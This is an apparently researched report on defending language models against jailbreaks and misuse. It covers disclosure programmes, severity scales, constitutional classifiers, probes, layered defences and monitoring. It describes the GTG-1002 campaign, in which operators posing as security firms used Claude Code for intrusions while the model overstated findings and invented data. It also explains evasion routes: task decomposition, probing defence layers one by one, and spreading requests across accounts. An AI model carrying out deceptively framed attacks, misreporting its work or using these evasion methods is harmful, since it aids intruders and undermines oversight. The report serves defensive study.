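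Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a response.

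Google is right about the underlying weakness, since years of work have not produced a model that reliably refuses every harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are also right that blocking a known method can take much less time, as the experiments by Peng and colleagues and Sangfor's updates show. Google's point does not justify turning reports away, because a good record of what went wrong would help even with a fix that takes years, and a quick patch could reduce misuse in the meantime.

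One method can work on several companies' models, so developers also need to share reports with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information under an agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and coordinate publication after a fix.

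The proposed clearinghouse is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and it will shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working only if developers respond to the reports. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks appear and how long each company takes to fix them. Those figures would give much better estimates of r and T than a 2023 website can.

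### Which jailbreaks should developers fix first?

More reports are of limited use if developers cannot tell which ones are serious. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has four axes similar to those in Anthropic's scale. The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3 (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

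| Axis | What it measures | A score of 0 in the Forum's version | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What the jailbreak adds to existing tools | No improvement on them | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | How many kinds of task it unlocks | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | How much effort and skill it takes to use | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
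| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | How hard it is to obtain | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first and third axes measure different skills, so a jailbreak that is difficult to use may still give an experienced hacker new abilities, while an easy one may add nothing to what that hacker already knows. Because of the last axis, a leak can make a jailbreak more serious overnight, even though the model has not changed.

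Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if no patch is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational and the scoring stops.

The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. It also gives more weight to capability gain, whose score, according to Tom's Hardware, sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small capability gain could still earn many points for being broad, easy to use and public. The Forum's ceiling should limit that jailbreak's rating. This is an improvement if the aim is to measure uplift, but testers then need to score capability gain especially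 carefully.

Both scales compare the jailbreak with the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak could have been severe if it let a model find the flaw before anyone else did. The same jailbreak would score zero today if it let the model find only that flaw, because every security scanner now detects it. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind Fable 5's withdrawal would also be CJS-0, because other available models could produce the same results.

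A moving comparison makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but it can lower a jailbreak's rating without any fall in the harm an attacker could do. For example, if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of better-protected models can be rated lower because attackers have an alternative. The Forum says that a rating of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

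The four axes do not count how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. The scale in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does, and it rates a method as more dangerous if it works across many models and vendors. That information would help a clearinghouse decide whom to notify, even if it stays separate from the severity score. The Forum's framework is also provisional. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari's *Explained*, and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

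### Making the next attack too expensive

Vassilev, whose proof concerns the existence of successful prompts, still recommends patching. Under his plan, described in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, red teams search constantly for new attacks, developers update the safeguards against each one, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

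FAR.AI's figures help show how close different models are to that goal. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two models was above $14,200.

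To see the effect of such a difference in the exposure model, suppose attackers together spend $10,000 a month looking for jailbreaks, and the developer patches each one after three days. If a jailbreak costs $278 to find, they find about 36 a month and have at least one that works 97% of the time. If it costs $14,200, they find one about every six weeks and have at least one that works 7% of the time. But if each $14,200 jailbreak lasts a month instead of three days, that share rises to about 51%. High search costs and fast patches therefore reinforce each other, and speed helps much less when jailbreaks are cheap to find.

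The $14,200 figure is a minimum for one kind of search, and skilled people may find a cheaper way. UK AISI often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At $500 an hour, ten hours of such work would cost $5,000. The institute's experts had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker lacks, so the same work would probably cost a criminal more. Still, a well-funded group could afford to jailbreak a model even if that model withstands a systematic search with public techniques.

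Getting a single harmful answer can take even less effort. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average for Gemini 4 Neon and 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan tests with attacks collected from its public competitions, so a beginner would probably need more. That is still a small number of attempts for anyone who can automate them and avoid a ban.

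Defenders also have to spend time and money on each round. Sangfor's process needs about two hours of staff time and six hours on eight high-end graphics processors, which is modest for a company, but its filter is small. Vassilev accepts that continuous updating may be expensive and considers the expense necessary for partial security. His third measure, recovering quickly, is needed because some attackers will have enough money or luck to succeed. But a company cannot undo the release of dangerous instructions that someone has already copied, the way it can restore a hacked system from a backup.

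## Do defences aimed at a whole category of harm hold up better?

A patch arrives only after someone has used the jailbreak. Developers want a safeguard that also stops attacks nobody has tried yet when the information could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. One approach is to write rules describing the forbidden content and train a classifier to recognise it, however the user asks for it. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

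The approach relies on attacks varying more than the harmful answers they produce. An attacker can word a request in millions of ways, but a useful answer about making a particular weapon has to contain much the same materials, quantities and steps. A classifier that recognises these can block the answer even if the attack is new. But as Glukhov and colleagues described, a filter that checks only the answer may miss the harm if the model can disguise its answer.

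### From written rules to training examples

The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers lists both restricted and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

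To turn the lists into training data, Sharma and colleagues have a language model without refusal training write questions for each category and answer them. Another model removes any refusals. Programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and each new version keeps the label of the original. The researchers also give a language model descriptions of known techniques and have it invent new attacks. They mix all of this with ordinary harmless questions and train the input and output classifiers on the result.

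The training therefore includes known attacks, as it does for a patch. But the written rules define what counts as harmful, and the attacks only give the classifiers examples of how people disguise it.

The researchers first train the output classifier on its score at every point in the text, then gradually shift the training towards the highest score so far, because that score determines whether the answer stops.

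### Thousands of hours of attacks

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

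Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

Many of the most successful participants succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points through volume. The partial successes therefore probably overstate how much dangerous information participants obtained.

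Willison (2025) was disappointed that the contest aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. His objection is strongest where one good answer is enough to cause harm. For long projects, Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer to each step 60% of the time, as their best participant did. If a project needs detailed answers to all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

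That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but in the contest some questions were much harder than others. Attackers got past the defences on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. An attacker who already knows how to do the best-protected steps has a much better chance of success than the calculation suggests.

A bigger problem with the test was that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A safeguard that blocks that much traffic will stop many attacks, but nobody could sell a product that used it.

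The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. When the researchers applied the same method to the wider set of weapons from the first contest, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which suggests that covering a wider category produces more false positives.

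The 4.4% comes from a static test, although some of the attacks used techniques that the developers had kept out of the training data. Anthropic ran a better test in February 2025, when it let the public attack a system guarded by the new classifiers. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. In the last two days, four people got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

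The participants had advantages that a real attacker might not have. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have updated them as attacks came in.

### What changed in 2026

Further tests uncovered a common weakness in the 2025 design. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attack could succeed if each looked harmless on its own. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a description of a replacement, which they call an exchange classifier, that checks the answer together with the question.

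The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. This first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, it is replaced by a probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

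The researchers had people attack all four designs. They counted a breach as high-risk if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
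| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier takes 100 units of compute and the probe takes almost none, the average falls to about 5.5 units per exchange. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the total added compute at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses.

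Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the 2026 tests, the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The fall in breaches is encouraging but is based on small numbers. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes for some of the later tests.

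Participants found four universal jailbreaks of the first design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the prize programme found one for the two-stage design, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version had no universal jailbreak after 1,736 hours, but it is hard to know what to conclude from this because the two-stage design also looked safe until more skilled people attacked it.

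Even a successful attack on these classifiers can leave the attacker with a worse model. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that beat the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

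### Reading the model's internal activity

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The model has already computed x in order to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. By the estimate of Sharma and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

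A probe that scores every token can raise false alarms, because one odd word may produce a high score. Sharma and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and give more weight to the points with the highest harm scores. Suppose two texts begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, because half the texts that begin with it are harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can score the paragraph as harmless, then give a high score when the dangerous content appears.

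The probe also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier that reads text. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible for a hosted model, where users cannot see the activations, but less convincing for an open-weight one, because Derya and Sunar used full access to beat JBShield, which also reads activations.

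In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on kinds of input that were not in the training data, and compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The table gives the share of each kind of attack that each method missed, except in the last two rows, which give false positives.

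| Test | Simple probe | Attention probe | Selected new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless security questions | 11% | 10% | 7% | 14% |
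| Ordinary coding requests | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The older probes missed nearly all harmful requests in very long inputs because they average over the whole text. For example, if a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score +10 each, and the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag the input. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which here is +10.

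Taking the highest result creates the opposite danger, because a text of 900,000 tokens has nearly 900,000 stretches of ten tokens, and a false alarm in any of them flags the whole input. One variant, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed only 4% of the disguised attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

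The new probe still missed 26% of attacks over several turns, although its training data had included such conversations. It also missed 42% of disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues call the disguised set adaptive, but a model rewrote each attack only once and nobody tailored the attacks to a particular probe. The researchers also tried a more elaborate procedure with feedback, but it did not work significantly better. A person who studied the probe might do better. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

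Passing the difficult cases to a larger model helps. In the best arrangement, the probe classifies the inputs it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of inputs. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide. Another setting of it also had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

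### The safety margin

A classifier usually gives a disguised harmful request a lower harm score than an open one. If the developer lowers the blocking threshold to catch the disguised request, the classifier also blocks harmless requests with similar scores. These blocked harmless requests make up the safety margin.

Suppose a system receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow rule blocks 90 of the harmful questions and 10,000 harmless ones, while a much broader rule blocks 99 harmful questions and 200,000 harmless ones. The broader rule therefore blocks about 21,000 more harmless questions for each extra harmful one it stops. No developer would accept that trade-off to prevent insults or film piracy, but some would accept it to prevent help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

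Developers can express this judgement in numbers. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by giving a weight of 50 to errors on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. This protects ordinary users well from false alarms, but people who work in security face more of them because their questions look most like attacks.

The same happens with Anthropic's classifiers. A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average across all traffic, but few people ask a chatbot about toxins, and those who do will be refused more often. Sharma and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifier did.

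Claude Fable 5 shows how large the margin can be. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. Anthropic says its assessments had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. It could have held back the whole model until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimates that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The earlier release benefited people who used Fable 5 for other things, but people with medical or biological questions got the older model's answers.

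Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and it could help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks.

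If 1,000 biology requests a day had gone to the weaker model before, about 150 would do so now. That suggests most of the requests originally sent to the weaker model were ones Anthropic itself considers harmless. The company gives no absolute numbers and no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It reports only having checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

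A better classifier can reduce false positives without missing more attacks, because retraining changes the scores as well as the threshold. But narrowing the classifier probably removed some protection. When it blocked nearly all biology, attackers had to disguise a request as unrelated to biology. Now they only have to make it look like harmless biology, which should be easier.

Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5, so the model is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Legitimate research in these fields can look just like weapons work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported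 five cases in which the company had banned working scientists over research that could support such weapons. Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. For researchers like these, the company plans to rely on verifying who the user is, which a classifier that reads only text cannot do.

### The arithmetic of layers

No single classifier in these tests stopped every attack, so developers combine several. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

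Layers often share weaknesses, because developers train them on similar data and an unusual disguise may fool them all. Suppose that a share c of attacks always gets past every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% overall, it must miss (0.1 − c)/(1 − c) of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three layers is then

c + (1 − c) × ((0.1 − c)/(1 − c))³.

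| Attacks that fool every layer (c) | Each layer alone misses | All three together miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the layers share a weakness to 1% of attacks, the system lets through about ten times as many attacks as it would if the layers were independent. Testing each layer by itself would not reveal the problem, since every layer still misses 10% of attacks. So it matters that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes.

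Sharma and colleagues tested some layers together by running a random tenth of the prompts from their first contest against partial versions of the system. With only the model's own refusal training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the second classifier stopped three quarters of what the first had let through. Even a model without refusal training gave a harmful enough answer only 16% of the time, because many participants had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them.

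An attacker can also learn from which layer of a defence blocks an attempt. With three layers that each let through one attempt in ten, an attacker who knows only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked a message, the attacker may be able to beat the layers one at a time, at about ten attempts each, or about 30 in total. This works only if a method that beats one layer still beats it after the attacker adds whatever is needed to beat the next.

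In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered defence from open-weight models. Ordinary attacks failed every time, but an attack developed in stages got past the defence on 71% of plainly harmful requests. Developers can make such attacks harder by giving the user the same message whichever layer blocked the request. They can also limit the number of attempts, because even 30 blocked messages about weapons are a good reason to look at an account.

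### Broad defences need patches too

In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. The attack triggered a great many flags and would probably have got an ordinary account banned, but the institute ran its GPT-5 tests on accounts exempt from bans. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

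Anthropic and OpenAI responded by adding measures against that particular attack. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Anthropic designed the exchange classifier after testers had exposed the weakness in the 2025 design, so it was also a response to known attacks, one that patched the structure of the defence. The classifier updates tested by Peng and colleagues and by Sangfor covered many variants of each attack, so they were broader than a simple block. Most deployed systems combine patches with defences aimed at a whole category of harm, so the choice is largely how much effort to put into each.

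The published results favour broad defences, but not conclusively. When Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held out for days against hundreds of people competing for a prize. But the search often had to make an assistant carry out one planted instruction, while the contestants had to obtain eight detailed answers about chemical weapons with one method. Anthropic also had far more money and staff than most of the academic groups whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke.

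Few studies have tested broad defences and specific patches against the same attackers with the same budget. Sharma and colleagues compared four designs, all of them broad. A fair test would compare two copies of one model, one protected by a classifier built from written rules and the other by a filter that the developer retrains after each successful attack. Both would have to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and the same experts would attack each for the same number of hours. Without a fixed refusal rate, the broad defence could do better just by blocking more requests, as Anthropic's first prototype did.

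Even if these defences clearly hold up better, they do so only for the harms that their rules describe. A classifier for chemical weapons doesn't block fraud, and Davies's team found one model far easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests than for biological misuse. To cover another category, the developer has to write new rules, find experts who can say what is dangerous in that field, and accept a new set of false positives. This is easier for weapons that few people have a good reason to ask about than for cybersecurity, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

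## What can safeguards do when each request looks legitimate?

A security engineer trying to repair a program and a criminal trying to break into it can both ask a model to find the program's flaws. They can use the same words and benefit from the same answer, and neither needs a jailbreak. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the program's owner has agreed, which usually isn't clear from the text.

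A patch can do little about this kind of misuse, because it would block the engineer too.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

After Fable 5 returned to users in July 2026, Anthropic published the rules behind the model's cyber classifiers, which sort requests into four categories. In the table, a penetration test is an attack on an organisation's systems that the organisation has authorised, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

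| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
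| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading security software, but it blocks them because they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

Defenders lose the most in the high-risk category. Penetration testers do what an intruder would do, but with permission, and Anthropic says only the context separates the two. A classifier that reads text cannot verify that permission, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse these requests from everyone, including bug bounty hunters.

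Finding a flaw also stops counting as high-risk once other widely available models can find it. Defenders without trusted-partner access to Mythos 5 therefore get Anthropic's help with the hardest flaws only after attackers can find those flaws with other models.

Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it. It therefore blocks the automated writing of exploits rather than every search for flaws. This limit is sensible because a defender can often fix a flaw without a working exploit. However, a penetration tester may need one to show a client that the flaw is serious.

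### The GTG-1002 campaign

A user can claim to have permission, and a model cannot verify the claim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 exploited this. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

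The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and mostly used standard open-source penetration testing tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

The group used deception to get past Claude's safety training, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

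This is good evidence that monitoring can catch misuse that checks of single requests miss, but weaker evidence that it does so in time, because some intrusions succeeded and Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active. The account also comes from Anthropic alone. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its work. That obstacle was not a safeguard, and more reliable models would remove it.

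### Harmless parts of a harmful task

A user can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Honest applicants also ask for help with cover letters and interview questions, so such requests give no sign of fraud.

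An attacker can also split the parts between different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, started from the idea that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but harmful work. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. In one test, they tried to produce programs with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time.

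The gain depended on the weaker model. Mixtral, another open-weight model, already succeeded 25% of the time alone and reached only 31% with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain. All these models are now old, but the main lesson still applies. The stronger model did only innocent work, so even training it to refuse every harmful request would not have stopped the misuse.

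Later models have the same problem. Brown and colleagues got more correct answers to forbidden biology questions from GPT-5 through decomposition than through any jailbreak they tried. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that agents refused whole harmful tasks far more often than the parts. Three guard models judged about 97% of the parts harmless, and they were arguably right, since looking something up in a database is harmless until someone combines it with the other steps. A developer who retrained a filter to block such requests would also block ordinary office work.

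### A hundred malicious requests in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless requests when misuse is rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would flag 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
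| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 50,000 |
| Missed or allowed | 1 | about 9,950,000 |

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to review them all. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.001%.

A less sensitive classifier can therefore be more useful to reviewers. One that caught half of the malicious requests but wrongly flagged 0.01% of the harmless ones would produce 50 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so reviewers would find one malicious request in every 21 flags. A misuser who sent many malicious requests would still be likely to trigger an alarm, even though the classifier would miss half of them.

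### Monitoring accounts and whole tasks

Combining the flags from each account helps even more. Suppose all 100 malicious requests in the first example come from one account, and the harmless ones come from a million people who send ten each. The developer investigates only accounts with at least three flags, and the malicious account has about 99. If false alarms occur independently, only about 15 of the million innocent accounts reach three, so reviewers examine about 16 accounts instead of 50,000 messages.

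In practice, false alarms cluster on the same users. A toxicologist's ten questions will resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one may flag all ten. The attacker can also spread the 100 requests over 50 accounts, two from each, so that no account reaches three flags.

Brown and colleagues tested whether monitoring by account could detect decomposition. They first measured how well Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight classifier, could tell from single prompts whether they came from an attack. The score was the chance that the classifier would rate a random attack prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 71% on jailbreaks and 60% on the parts of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 89% and 76%, so it still had trouble with decomposition.

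They then built a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% for judging single prompts to 86% for judging users. With the smaller classifier, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the benefit seems to depend on a model that can recognise a pattern across prompts.

An attacker can respond by sending many harmless requests among the harmful ones. This defeats a monitor that stores only recent messages, so Brown and colleagues keep the most suspicious messages instead. The table gives the share of flags that were correct when each method caught 90% of its targets.

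| Harmful share of the attacker's prompts | Each prompt judged separately | Most suspicious prompts judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Hiding harmful prompts among harmless ones made the first method almost useless but weakened the second much less. Still, more than four in five of the second method's flags were wrong. At that rate, a flag might justify a closer look at an account but not an automatic ban.

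A monitor can also judge each action in a long task in light of the earlier ones. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which involved decomposed tasks. When each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless tasks, one that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful decomposed tasks, while one that judged the latest action using the whole history caught 94%.

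The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the moment it carried out the final goal. The best monitor did this on 50% of the decomposed tasks, and almost all the badly timed alarms were early. The 50% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm threshold on the same transcripts they used to score the monitors. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

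An early alarm is better than a late one for preventing misuse, so the timing score makes these monitors look worse than they are. But an early alarm may give a reviewer little evidence. Most of the early alarms the researchers examined came at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm.

The 10% false positive rate is a more serious limitation, because a service that handled ten million harmless tasks would wrongly flag a million of them. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good scores on their benchmark do not show that a monitor can resist someone trying to evade it. A single language model generated the transcripts, including made-up results for every tool the agent used, so real tasks may be harder to judge.

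With Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5, a monitor could follow a short campaign but would lose the beginning of a three-month weapons project. A developer could keep a few suspicious prompts for longer, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. This would store less about each user than keeping a full history would, but the stored prompts might well be the ones the user least wants anyone to read.

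### Checking who is asking

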